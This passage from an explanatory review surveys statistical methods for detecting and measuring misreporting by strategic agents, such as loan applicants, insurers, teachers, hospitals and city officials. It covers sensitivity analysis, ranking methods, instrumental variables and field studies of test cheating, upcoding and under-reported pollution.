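With dozens of placebos, an analyst can see how far estimates typically stray from zero when nobody is lying. If they often stray by 15 points, an estimate of 20% is weak evidence of lying. This calibration assumes that the placebos as a group are subject to the same range of biases as the rewarded feature, and it makes real lying harder to detect. Averaging the placebo estimates is worse, because biases in opposite directions can cancel out.

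Bots and colleagues also warn that negative controls can be poor at detecting biases that pull effects towards zero, and that *positive controls* may detect them better. The bank could make a positive control by taking clean records, changing "no job" to "job" for randomly chosen people, and checking whether the estimator finds the right share of false reports. But because these false reports are random, the test can't show how well the estimator works when agents choose their lies carefully.

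### How wrong would the assumptions have to be?

Even if the bank can't prove its assumptions, it can calculate how far they would have to fail to change its conclusion. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. The simplest version keeps the apparent effect at 0.32 and varies the true effect of a job in the new data:

| True effect in the new data | Misreporting rate |
|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0% |
| 0.36 | 11% |
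| 0.40 | 20% |
| 0.44 | 27% |
| 0.48 | 33% |

If the bank is confident that the true effect is still between 0.36 and 0.44, the misreporting rate is between 11% and 27%, before allowing for chance. The estimate of 20% would fall to zero only if the true effect had fallen by 20%. An estimate of 5% would fall to zero if the effect had fallen by 5%, which could easily happen. An estimate of 60% would be much harder to explain this way, because the effect would have to have fallen by 60%.

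*Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) also varies the size of the failure directly, so analysts don't need to know much about the hidden variables behind it. They still have to decide what size is plausible.

Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, break the problem into two parts. They study what happens when researchers apply the result of a trial to a different population, much as the bank applies the clean effect to its new applicants. If a hidden variable changes the size of the effect, then in their basic model

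bias = how strongly the variable changes the effect × how much its average differs between the populations

For example, suppose a job raises repayment by 0.20 for people with savings and 0.60 for people without. If half of the people in the clean data have savings, the average effect there is 0.40. If 70% of the people in the new data have savings, the average effect is 0.32. The bias is 0.08, which is the 0.40 gap between the two groups' effects multiplied by the 0.20 difference in the share with savings. That is enough to produce the bank's 20% estimate even if nobody lied. A variable that changed the effect by only 0.10 couldn't do this, because its share would have to differ by 80 percentage points between the two datasets.

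The bank can compare this threshold with variables it has measured. Suppose a job helps older applicants by 0.20 more than younger ones, and the share of older applicants differs by 10 percentage points between the datasets. Multiplying these gives 0.02 for age. A hidden variable would need a product four times as large to account for the whole estimate.

The accuracy of the answer depends on how strong the analyst assumes the hidden variable to be. Asiaee and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true effect. Their range for the bias never included the true value when they assumed too weak a hidden variable, but always included it once the assumed strength reached the real one.

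Their method starts from a randomised trial, while the bank's clean data may contain confounding. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) develops a *robustness value*, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would need to be to change a conclusion. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends this kind of analysis to machine-learning models. Zapzalka and colleagues suggest adapting sensitivity analysis to misreporting, but leave this to future work.

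Comparisons with measured variables are also limited by how they treat the hidden confounder. *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) points out that the standard method either assumes the confounder is unrelated to the measured variables or considers only the part of it that is unrelated. Savings are related to age, so the bank would have to ask how much savings matter among people of the same age. A hidden variable can also be much stronger than anything in the records. For an insurer, the severity of an illness may affect a patient's chance of dying far more than age or sex does, so a hidden variable four times as strong as age is plausible.

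## What can be learned without trustworthy comparison data?

So far we have assumed that the bank has a year of clean data. Many decision-makers have none, because the rule is older than their records or because agents always had some other reason to exaggerate. Without such data, the bank wouldn't know that a job raises the chance of repayment by 0.40, so it couldn't tell how much false reports have lowered the observed figure of 0.32. It would have to look instead at how other agents report, at a second measurement of the same feature, or at what happens when it changes the rule.

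### Comparing agents with each other

A government that pays several insurers may only need to know which one to audit first, not exactly how many of their diagnoses are false. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, therefore try to rank agents, such as insurers, by how willing they are to inflate their reports.

In their model, an insurer's patients truly have an illness at some rate d*. The insurer chooses to report the rate d that gives the highest value of

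R(d) − λ × c(d − d*)

R is the payment for reporting the rate d. The function c is the cost of exaggerating by d − d*, which includes the work of producing evidence and the risk of a penalty. λ (lambda), the *gaming deterrence parameter*, scales that cost, so an insurer with a low λ exaggerates readily. In this paper, "gaming" means reporting a rate higher than the true one, which is misreporting.

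All insurers face the same R and c, so they differ only in λ and in how ill their patients are. The payment rises with the reported rate, at a steady or slowing pace. The cost is zero for an honest report and rises ever faster as the exaggeration grows.

In an example from Chang and colleagues, R(d) = d and c is the square of the exaggeration. The insurer then exaggerates by 1 ÷ (2λ), the point at which one more false report costs as much as it earns.

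| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 10 | 30 |
| True rate of illness | 5% | 12% |
| Exaggeration | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Share of reports that are false | 50% | 12% |
| Lowest λ that fits the reported rate | 5 | 3.66 |

The government sees only the reported rates. It could work out A's λ exactly if it knew how much of A's 10% was exaggeration, but it knows only that the exaggeration can't be more than the whole 10%. If A invented every case, λ would be 1 ÷ (2 × 0.10) = 5. If A invented none, λ would be infinite, since no reward would tempt A to lie. So A's λ could be anything from 5 upwards, and by the same reasoning B's could be anything from 3.66 upwards.

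Both bounds are correct, but ranking the insurers by them gives the wrong order. B's bound is lower even though B is much more honest. The bound depends only on the reported rate, and B's rate is higher because its patients are sicker.

The solution is to ask what each insurer would have reported for the other's patients. A reports 10% for its own patients, and B would have reported 6.7% for them. B reports 13.7% for its own patients, and A would have reported 17%. A exaggerates more in both comparisons. Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the insurer with the lower λ reports the higher rate for the same patients.

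Nobody observes what B would have reported for A's patients, so the analyst has to estimate it. This is a potential outcome in which the insurer plays the part of the treatment. The steps are:

1. Train a model to predict whether a patient gets the diagnosis, from the patient's characteristics and insurer.
2. Take A's patients and predict their diagnoses twice, once with the insurer set to A and once with it set to B.
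3. Do the same for B's patients, and average the differences.
4. Repeat for every pair of insurers, and sort the insurers by the results.

The measured characteristics must capture everything that makes one insurer's patients truly sicker than another's. There must also be overlap between the insurers' patients.

Ranking is easier than estimating an amount, because only the direction of each difference has to be right. If no estimated difference is off by more than 1 percentage point, every pair that truly differs by more than 1 point is ranked correctly. Deciding whether an insurer exaggerates by more than a set amount would require knowing the cost function. Chang and colleagues doubt that anyone knows it, because penalties for inflating diagnoses are rare.

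### How well the ranking works

Chang and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated agents with 500 cases each. They set each agent's λ, so they knew the correct order. They also varied how much the agents' cases differed, creating ten datasets at each of eleven levels.

When the cases differed a lot, an auditor who checked the first seven agents in the best ranking found 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% using an outlier detector and 35% expected from choosing seven agents at random. Sorting agents by their reported rates was worse than choosing at random when the differences were largest. This can happen if the worst offenders have the healthiest patients, because their inflated totals still look modest.

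When the agents' cases didn't differ, the same method lost its advantage. Averaged over every possible number of audits, it found 61% of the worst five agents, while the outlier detector found 65%. Another causal method still found about 76%, so the choice of method matters too. In all of these simulations, the analyst could see every relevant characteristic of the cases, and agents with identical cases differed only in their willingness to exaggerate.

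The researchers also tried the method on the records of 37,893 people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays healthcare providers for each service. They treated each US state as a single agent and compared the states' rates of uncomplicated diabetes diagnoses in 2019, adjusting for patients' demographics and 2018 diagnoses.

No correct ranking of states exists to compare theirs with, so they checked whether it was related to any of 104 statistics about healthcare in each state. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which some researchers suspect of inflating diagnoses more than other providers do. But the correlations were weak. The strongest, with the share of outpatient physical and speech therapy providers that were for-profit, was 0.29 (p = 0.036). The next, with the ratio of for-profit to non-profit hospitals, was 0.27 (p = 0.053),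 and the other three had p-values above 0.1. Among 104 statistics, about five should have p-values below 0.05 by chance, so these correlations are barely evidence that the ranking works.

Adjusting for earlier diagnoses also assumes that those diagnoses were true. If a state's providers invented illnesses in 2018 as well, their patients look sicker than they are, so the diagnoses from 2019 look less excessive.

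### When better care looks like gaming

A more basic problem is that the method treats every remaining difference between agents as gaming. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores differences in the quality of care.

Suppose two insurers have identical patients, 12% of whom have an illness that doctors often miss. Insurer C screens everyone and honestly reports 12%. Insurer D finds the illness in only 8%, falsely reports it in another 2%, and so reports 10%. C ranks as the worse offender, although all of its reports are true and a fifth of D's are false. The direct-effect estimate in the loan simulation was wrong in the same way.

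Even a correct ranking doesn't measure how much lying there is. One insurer always ranks first, whether all of them are nearly honest or all of them lie constantly. The order also may not match the misreporting rates. In the example, an insurer with a λ of 10 always exaggerates by 5 points, which makes half of its reports of illness false if 5% of its patients are ill, but only a fifth if 20% are. A government could use the ranking to decide which insurers to investigate first, but penalising an insurer for its position would be wrong. Chang and colleagues suggest first running the method alongside existing audits without acting on its results.

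### A second imperfect measurement

Suppose the bank can't check whether applicants have jobs, but it can see who has a monthly travel pass. A pass is a poor sign of employment, because plenty of workers drive and plenty of people without jobs take the bus. Yet under strong assumptions, it can reveal the misreporting rate without any clean data. The following numbers are invented. They describe the 400 applicants who report a job:

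| | Repaid | Did not repay | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a travel pass | 200 | 60 | 77% |
| Has no travel pass | 88 | 52 | 63% |

We assume that a pass is connected with repayment only through employment. Then people who really have jobs repay equally often whether or not they have a pass, and the same is true of people without jobs. If all 400 people had reported honestly, the two rows would show the same repayment rate. The rates differ because some of the 400 have no job. These people are less likely to have a pass and less likely to repay, so in the group as a whole, people with passes repay more often.

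The strength of this link gives the misreporting rate, m. If nobody hides a job, the 600 applicants who report no job show what people without jobs are like. Suppose that 40% of them repay and 25% have a pass. Then

m ÷ (1 − m) = excess ÷ (repayment gap × pass gap)

- The excess is the share of the 400 who both repaid and have a pass, minus the share expected if the two were unrelated. That is 0.50 − 0.72 × 0.65 = 0.032.
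- The repayment gap between people who report a job and people who don't is 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32.
- The pass gap between the same groups is 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40.

The right-hand side is 0.032 ÷ 0.128 = 0.25, so m is 0.20. The true effect of a job is therefore 0.32 ÷ 0.80 = 0.40. The bank now has both numbers, which it couldn't separate using reports and repayments alone.

*Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment* (Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) presents a general version that allows errors in both directions. If every variable is yes-or-no, there are seven unknowns. They are the share of people with a job and the six rates at which people with and without a job report one, have a pass and repay. The data also supply seven independent numbers, because there are eight combinations of report, pass and repayment, and their shares must add up to 1.

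The equations still have two mirror-image solutions, because they are the same whichever of the two hidden groups has jobs. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen choose between the solutions by assuming that the report is better than a random guess. For example, it is enough to assume that people with jobs are more likely to report having one than people without jobs are.

Their main interest is the effect of the hidden feature. They use the method to estimate the effect of Alzheimer's disease on the size of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, with two parts of a cognitive test in place of a definite diagnosis. The same equations also give the error rates. Solving them directly can produce impossible probabilities when the sample is limited, so much of the paper develops a more stable estimation method.

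### Why deliberate errors are harder

The method assumes that, among people with the same true status and the same measured characteristics, the report, the second measurement and the outcome are unrelated to each other. People who lie can break this assumption in several ways.

People who invent a job may fake the second measurement too. If all 80 of them also buy a travel pass to make the story convincing, the formula gives −10%. They may also differ from other people without jobs. If they have savings and repay 60% of the time, while the repayment rate among all people without jobs stays at 40%, the estimate falls from 20% to about 9%.

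The error can also go the other way. Well-organised people may be more likely both to buy monthly passes and to repay on time. The table could then look the same even if nobody had lied, and the formula would still give 20%. A good second measurement therefore can't be influenced by agents and has no link of its own with the outcome. For a diagnosis, a result from an independent laboratory would be better than a second note from the insurer's nurse.

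Yanagi (2017), in *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment*, discusses the same difficulty with education. People may misremember their qualifications or exaggerate them to help their careers, and such errors can be related to things the researcher hasn't measured. Yanagi's method can allow for lies that depend on measured characteristics, but not, in general, for lies that depend on unmeasured ones that also affect wages.

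Following people over time doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose repayment rates would have moved in parallel among people who really have jobs and people who don't. *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment* shows that the rates may still diverge between people who *report* a job and people who don't. This could happen if people started lying because their finances were getting worse.

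### What an instrument adds

An *instrumental variable*, or instrument, changes the true feature, is unrelated to the confounders, and affects the outcome only through the feature. The randomly offered job training discussed earlier is an instrument for employment. If some reports of employment are false, the data usually give only a range for the effect of employment.

Jiang and Ding calculate such ranges for three randomised studies, assuming that any errors in the records of who received the treatment are random. In a trial comparing two operations for a ruptured aneurysm, the choice of operation changed the death rate within 30 days by an estimated 13.1 percentage points. If the records of who had which operation contain errors, the effect could be anywhere from 7.4 to 13.1 points. In a study of vitamin A and infant survival in Indonesia, the range was 0.3 to 100 points, so its upper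 end was useless. These ranges don't include sampling uncertainty, which was large in the aneurysm trial.

The same calculation puts limits on the error rates without needing clean data. In the aneurysm trial, at most 9.2% of the patients who didn't have the newer, less invasive operation could have been wrongly recorded as having had it. But the lower limit is zero, so the calculation can't show that any of the records are false.

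Sometimes no possible error rate can explain the results. In the third study, researchers sent randomly chosen doctors letters encouraging them to give flu jabs. For random errors to explain the results, the records would have had to identify more than 800% of vaccinated people correctly. The data were therefore enough to show that something else was wrong with the assumptions.

Yanagi shows that one more variable can narrow the range to a single estimate. This variable can be another instrument, a second measurement or an ordinary background characteristic. It must be related to the true feature but must not change the error rates or the size of the feature's effect. Using two indicators of whether people lived near a college, Yanagi estimates how much education raises wages and finds that the usual method overestimates the effect because some people misreport their education.

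For a bank, the condition on error rates is hard to guarantee. A training course might help people find work and also teach them what lenders like to hear. The course would then change how many people lie as well as how many have jobs.

### Changing the rule

The bank also controls the scoring rule. If it changes the reward for having a job and observes both reports and repayments, it is running an experiment. Several papers use this idea to find out which features affect an outcome.

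In *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021), Harris, Ngo and colleagues imagine a university that considers applicants one at a time. It predicts their college grades from their high school grades and scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. Family background affects all three, and the university can't measure it. So the university randomly varies how much weight it gives to high school grades and to the SAT, and tells each applicant the current weights. Applicants put more effort into whichever counts for more.

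The weights are an instrument. They change applicants' features, they affect college grades only through those features, and they are unrelated to family background because the university chose them at random. The method, *two-stage least squares*, works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each feature changes when the weights change.
2. Estimate how much college grades change when the weights change.
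3. Work out which effects of the features on college grades would connect the two. With only one feature, this means dividing the second result by the first.

Harris and colleagues tested this with simulated applicants loosely based on 1,000 real students. They set the true effect of high school grades on college grades to 0.5 and the true effect of SAT scores to zero. In ordinary regression, each 100 extra SAT points still appeared to raise the college grade average by about 0.05, even after 5,000 applicants. The new method's estimate approached the correct value of zero.

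The university can make small random changes to a sensible rule rather than use absurd weights, but smaller changes require more applicants. Halving the variance of the weights roughly doubles the error, and offsetting that takes four times as many applicants. The method also assumes that every relationship is linear and that applicants know the rule and respond to it in the best possible way. Harris and colleagues say researchers need to check these assumptions about behaviour in each setting before relying on the results.

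*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) uses a similar approach. In its main example, a car insurer gives discounts to people who take a driving course. If the people who take the course for the discount then have fewer accidents, the insurer learns that the course makes them safer, not just that careful drivers sign up for courses.

Their method can estimate the true effect of every feature only if the insurer sees everything about drivers that affects accidents. In another of their examples, a motorcycle licence makes people slightly safer because they understand what motorcyclists will do. But learning to ride also makes them more reckless, and the insurer can't see recklessness. If the insurer rewards the licence, accidents rise, and it could wrongly conclude that the licence itself is harmful. Harris and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that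 the hidden factor, such as family background, doesn't change in response to the rule.

These experiments have a price. Shavit and colleagues note that decisions are less accurate while the decision-maker tries out different rules.

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) shows that a decision-maker may learn something just by updating its rule regularly. Suppose a university finds that applicants whose parents arrive in expensive cars tend to do well, and starts rewarding expensive cars. Families then rent expensive cars, which stop predicting success, so the next update gives cars less weight.

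The university learns this way only about features that people change. In another example, raising one feature by a unit improves the outcome by 1, while raising a second feature by a unit improves it by 2. The initial rule gives more weight to the first feature, so everyone works on that. The update correctly estimates the first feature's effect as 1, but there are no data on the second, so a standard procedure gives it a weight of zero. Nobody ever has a reason to improve the second feature, even though it is more valuable. Bechavod and colleagues solve this by putting a large weight on features that people haven't yet changed.

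### What happens when some of the changes are false

All three papers assume that agents really change their features. The rented cars are a real change, even though they don't improve anyone's chances at university. Bechavod and colleagues say explicitly that "deceitful manipulations would not help" to reveal which features matter, because lying about a feature never affects the outcome.

Lies also distort the estimates. Suppose the bank randomly divides its applicants in half and tells one half that it will reward having a job. In the half without the reward, 20 out of every 100 people report a job, all truthfully. In the other half, 30 out of every 100 report one. Of the 10 extra reports, 6 are true and 4 are false.

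Each real job raises the chance of repayment by 0.40, so there are 6 × 0.40 = 2.4 extra repayments per 100 applicants. The bank divides this by the 10 extra reports and gets an effect of 0.24. But other combinations would give the same result:

| Real jobs among the 10 extra reports | True effect of a job | Extra repayments | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
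| 4 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 0.24 |

If the bank knows that the true effect is 0.40, it can calculate that 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 60% of the extra reports are real. Otherwise it can't tell the rows apart. The estimator that uses clean data also requires the true effect. The other 40% of the extra reports are false, but the misreporting rate among all 30 people who report a job is 4 out of 30, or about 13%.

Choosing the rule at random removes the confounding but not the lies, because the rule causes them. With the job training, people lied at the same rate whether or not they received an offer, and the estimated effect came out too high. Here the reward leads people to lie, so the estimate comes out too low. Jiang and Ding give a formula that corrects for errors that depend on the instrument. To use it, the bank would need to know what share of the people without jobs lied in each half (zero in one and 4 out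 of 74 in the other), which is what it is trying to find out.

The estimate of 0.24 still correctly describes how much repayment rises for each extra job that people report when the bank introduces this reward, but it is wrong as an estimate of the effect of a job on repayment. Confusing the two could lead a decision-maker to drop a feature that matters. If half of the improvement in high school grades came from forged transcripts, the method of Harris and colleagues would estimate the effect of grades at about 0.25 instead of 0.5. If all of it did, the estimate would be zero, and grades would look as irrelevant as the SAT.

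The bank could estimate the missing 0.40 from the half without the reward. Applicants in that half have no reason to lie, so the bank can compare repayment between those with jobs and those without. This in effect creates clean data, so it again depends on the assumptions that clean data require.

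## How have field studies separated real change from false reports?

A class's test scores may jump because the teacher taught the pupils more or because somebody corrected their answer sheets. A city's air may look cleaner because factories closed or because officials left out the worst readings. Researchers have studied both cases, along with hospitals whose patients appeared to become sicker when the hospitals were paid more for sicker patients. The researchers looked for other evidence that only a real change would affect, such as the next year's scores, the treatment patients received or satellite readings of the same air. None of these studies used the estimator of Zapzalka and colleagues.

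### Test scores that don't last

Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, studied Chicago's public schools from 1993 to 2000, using every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave in a yearly multiple-choice exam in reading and maths. The data cover more than 40,000 classes, counting each year separately. The true feature is what pupils can answer by themselves, and the reported feature is the score from the answer sheet.

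The first sign of cheating was a large gain followed by a small one. Pupils should keep some of what they really learn, but correcting their answers teaches them nothing. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 (the smallest) to 1 (the largest), followed the same pupils into the next year, and calculated

(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores about 1.71, while one that ranks 0.95 in both years scores about 0.91.

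The second sign was an unusual pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry will probably change the answers to the same run of questions for many pupils, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to arise by chance. They also measured how similar the pupils' answers were overall, whether the similarity was concentrated on a few questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

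In one class, over half of the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the exam, where the questions are hardest. The class gained 1.7 grade equivalents (each roughly a school year's progress) in a year, compared with an average of 0.9. The next year its pupils' scores fell. The few pupils who didn't share the suspicious answers made ordinary gains in both years.

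Either sign can appear by chance, so the estimate depends on how often they appear together:

cheating classes = classes with both signs − (all classes × S × A)

S is the share of honest classes with strange score changes, and A is the share of honest classes with strange answers. Suppose both are 3%. Then about 1 honest class in 1,000 would have both signs by chance. If 12 classes in 1,000 have both, about 11 of them are probably cheating, though the formula can't be used to identify which ones.

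Nobody knows which classes are honest, so Jacob and Levitt estimated S and A from classes that were only slightly unusual on the other sign, where there should be few cheats. They assumed that the most unusual honest classes would follow the same pattern. In most of the data, classes with stranger answers were hardly more likely to have strange score changes. Among the classes with the strangest answers, the likelihood rose steeply, which they attribute to cheating.

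They estimated that 1.1% to 2.1% of classes cheated on any one test, and 3.4% to 5.6% on at least one of the four tests in a given year, depending on how strict the cutoffs were. Their headline figure is 4–5% of classes a year, which they call a minimum because the method misses subtler cheating, such as giving pupils extra time.

To see how much cheating the method misses, they altered real answer sheets. When they corrected six answers for half of the pupils in a class, the method caught more than half of the classes if the six questions were consecutive, and more than a third if they were scattered. When they simulated a good teacher who produced the same gain honestly, it flagged fewer than 3% of classes. But when they raised the gain to nine questions for every pupil, it flagged nearly 40% of the honest classes as well as about 90% of the cheating ones. Only about one class in 1,000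 really makes gains that large, but the method could wrongly flag an exceptional teacher who achieved them.

### Honest gains fade too

Jacob and Levitt also checked how long gains lasted, identifying suspect classes by their answers rather than by the next year's scores. Among the 10% of classes with the largest gains in reading, those with ordinary answers had gained 0.59 grade equivalents more than the average class. A year later, their pupils had kept 81% of this extra gain. Pupils in the classes with the most suspicious answers had lost most of theirs.

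Fading score gains would by themselves be weak evidence of cheating. Research on teaching has generally found that much of what a good teacher adds to test scores disappears within a year or two, even without cheating. A class that does unusually well one year by luck will also usually do less well the next. A pupil who learns fractions in time for the exam and forgets them over the summer did know them on the day, so her score reflected a real change that later reversed.

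Comparing classes with suspicious answers to classes with ordinary answers is much more informative, because forgetting and luck can affect both. The comparison could still mislead if the suspicious classes had made larger gains and so had more to lose. Jacob and Levitt therefore looked at classes with gains in the top 5% and the top 1%. Even there, those with ordinary answers kept most of their gains.

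They tested several other innocent explanations:

- The method might find cheating in any data. Jacob and Levitt shuffled pupils into imaginary classes and ran it again, and it found none.
- Pupils might be copying from each other. In that case the same pupils should give suspicious answers in the next year too, but the correlation between years was only about 0.01.
- A teacher might have spent months on one topic, such as fractions. The most suspicious questions would then tend to be about that topic, but they were no more concentrated in suspected classes than in others.

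Classes that looked suspicious on three of the tests were about 50 times as likely to look suspicious on the fourth as classes that looked suspicious on none of those three. An adult with access to all the answer sheets would produce this pattern.

Cheating also responded to incentives. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms in reading, and it began making pupils in some grades repeat the year if they scored too low. In classes whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the estimated rate of cheating on a test by 0.43 percentage points, and the rule about repeating a year raised it by about 0.65 points. These are large increases compared with the overall rate of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change.

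Still, altered answer sheets can't explain much of the rise in Chicago's scores after 1996. Jacob and Levitt calculated that even if every extra case of cheating raised a class's scores by two grade equivalents, the city's average reading score would rise by only about 0.01. The rest could be learning, or it could be coaching, which this method isn't designed to detect.

### The supervised retest

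In the spring of 2002, the new head of Chicago's schools, Arne Duncan, invited Jacob and Levitt to try out their method. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* recounts that they retested 117 classes a few weeks after the original exam. This time, the pupils sat the test under close supervision. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003) summarises the results:

| Group | Gain on the original exam | Answers | Result of the retest |
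|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected cheating | Unusually large | Suspicious | Fell by more than a full grade equivalent |
| "Good teachers" | Large | Normal | Rose slightly in reading |
| Random selection | Any | Any | Fell slightly in reading |

Pupils may forget what they learned if the retest waits until the next year, which is the main weakness of waiting, but a few weeks is too short for them to forget a year's progress. Jacob and Levitt also chose the "good teachers" classes for their large gains, so if luck had caused those gains, these classes' scores should have dropped too. The random group shows how much scores fall just because pupils don't try as hard on a second test. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, conclude that their method can tell gains due to cheating from gains due to outstanding teaching.

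The retest is good evidence that the method picks out the right classes, but much weaker evidence of how many cheating classes it misses. If 5% of all classes cheat, the random group would have contained at most three cheating classes, too few to estimate a rate for the whole city. The 4–5% figure therefore depends on the assumptions about honest classes. The retest also can't show who changed the answers. The school system later investigated 29 classes that had suspicious answers and the largest falls in scores.

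### A price change for American hospitals

Retesting a patient is harder than retesting a pupil, because many illnesses have changed by the time anyone checks. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) instead compared several things hospitals might do when a diagnosis becomes more profitable.

Since 1984, the US government's own Medicare plan has paid hospitals a set price for each admission, based on the patient's diagnosis. The effects of these prices are hard to study because the prices usually follow hospitals' costs. If a price and the amount of treatment rise together, either could have caused the other. In 1988, however, a policy change greatly altered the prices for 43% of Medicare admissions for reasons unrelated to costs.

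A hospital can respond to a higher price in at least three ways, and each would appear in different records:

| Response | What would increase | What Dafny found |
|---|---|---|
| Admit more patients with the diagnosis | Admissions | No increase |
| Treat those patients more intensively | Costs, length of stay, operations and days in intensive care | Little sign of an increase, except for elective diagnoses |
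| Record the diagnosis for patients who would otherwise have had a cheaper one | The share of patients with the better-paid diagnosis | A clear increase |

The first two responses are real changes in what the hospital does, while the third, known as *upcoding*, changes only the record. For-profit hospitals upcoded the most, and Dafny estimates that the practice brought hospitals an extra $330 million to $425 million a year.

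The treatment measures also make it less likely that patients had suddenly become sicker, because sicker patients would probably have stayed longer and needed more operations. If Dafny had looked only at recorded diagnoses, a sudden rise in severe cases would have been consistent with either explanation.

The study doesn't rule out that hospitals may also have begun to record true complications that had not affected their payments before 1988. The $330–425 million includes any payments for those complications. For-profit hospitals have more reason to record both true and false complications, so their stronger response doesn't show whether the added complications were real.

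### Asking the patients in England

In *Using Patient-Reported Data to Identify the Effect of Prospective Payment on Upcoding*, Britteon and Sutton (2016) got the missing information, which conditions patients actually had, from the patients themselves. English patients who have certain planned operations fill in questionnaires about their health. Britteon and Sutton linked the answers of 114,277 patients, treated between April 2009 and March 2011, to the records that hospitals submitted for payment.

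Until April 2010, hospitals received up to $5,468 more for a repeat knee replacement if the patient had a recorded complication or *comorbidity* (another illness alongside the main one). After that, they received a flat rate. If hospitals had really been treating sicker patients because of the extra payment, both the hospitals' records and the patients' answers should have shown less illness once it ended. If hospitals had only been recording more illness, the patients' answers should have stayed the same.

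After the government announced the change, the share of patients whom hospitals recorded as having one of these conditions fell by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of patients who said they had one didn't fall. When the flat rate took effect, the share recorded by hospitals stayed the same, while the share reported by patients rose by 3.9 points. Anyone looking only at the hospitals' records at that point would have concluded that the new payment had no effect.

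This is good evidence that the drop came from a change in recording, because real illness did not fall with it. Patients can forget or misunderstand their diagnoses, but that would explain the difference only if they began making different mistakes at the time of the announcement.

Hospitals may have stopped inventing conditions, or they may have stopped recording real ones because doing so no longer earned them money, so we can't conclude that 10.2% of patients had false diagnoses. The second explanation is quite plausible in England. CHKS's *The quality of clinical coding in the NHS* reports on audits of 8,990 episodes of care in 2013/14, which found that hospitals consistently recorded too few comorbidities. The hospitals' records may therefore have become less accurate after the change.

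Two details are also hard to explain. First, the drop came with the announcement, but hospitals could still earn the higher rate until April, so a hospital inventing diagnoses for money had good reason to continue until then. Perhaps the announcement made hospitals worry about being checked. Second, the monthly number of patients recorded with a condition fell, but the number recorded without one didn't rise. If hospitals had merely relabelled the same patients, the second number should have risen by as much as the first fell. The total number of operations must have fallen too, and part of the drop in recorded illness may reflect a change in which patients hospitals were treating.

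Comparing the two sources patient by patient would help. If a hospital recorded diabetes in 100 patients and 30 of them said they had never had it, that 30% would be much closer to a misreporting rate than a difference between two averages.

### Automatic pollution monitors in China

While the English reform removed a reason to exaggerate, China's central government made it harder to submit false figures. City leaders' careers depended partly on meeting environmental targets, yet their own environmental bureaus collected and submitted the pollution readings with no outside check. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or write down a lower number. Under a new system, each monitoring station sent its readings straight to the central government in real time.

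In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) identified the exact day on which each of 123 cities, with 654 stations in total, switched to automatic monitors. They compared readings of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) just before and just after the switch, a method called a *regression discontinuity design*. Automating the monitors would not make a city's air change suddenly that day, so a sudden jump in the readings must come from the way the city measures or reports them.

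| Measure | Change at the switch |
|---|---|
| Reported PM10 | Up by 35 micrograms per cubic metre |
| Haze measured by satellite | None |
| Readings from US consulates in five cities | No significant change |
| Reported nitrogen dioxide | Up by 6% |
| Reported sulphur dioxide | No significant change |

The average reading after the switch was 99.5, and the jump was about 35% of that. The official figures had therefore left out roughly a third of the pollution.

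New equipment is also unlikely to explain the jump, because the cities kept the same PM10 instruments and measurement method. Most of the new equipment was for other pollutants. The weather didn't change at the switch. The new system required more hours of readings for each daily average (20 instead of 12), but Greenstone and colleagues checked that this couldn't produce the jump by itself.

Officials who wanted to hide their earlier under-reporting might have timed the switch for a day when the air was about to improve. But the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched at the government's deadline and so probably didn't choose the day.

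The other two pollutants, nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide, serve the same purpose as the placebo features that the bank could use to test its estimates. PM10 determined a city's official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so hiding the other two would have done much less for officials' careers. A general fault in the old system would probably have affected all three pollutants, but the jump was large only for PM10.

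Each city switched separately, so the method can also produce an estimate for each city. Of the 74 cities with good enough data, 33 showed a statistically significant jump. The estimated jump was more than 75 micrograms in 12 cities. Under-reporting was more common in poorer cities and in those with more real pollution. Earlier studies had found heaping just below an official pollution threshold, but this could show only that some cities were adjusting readings near that value, whereas the jump includes false readings at any level.

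But the jump measures only how much a city was hiding on the day of the switch, not whether the air had improved before then. Suppose a city had really cut its PM10 from 150 to 120, but was reporting 85. The jump of 35 would reveal the false part, and a journalist might conclude that the city had faked its whole improvement. To see the real cut of 30, you would need a trustworthy series of readings from before the switch.

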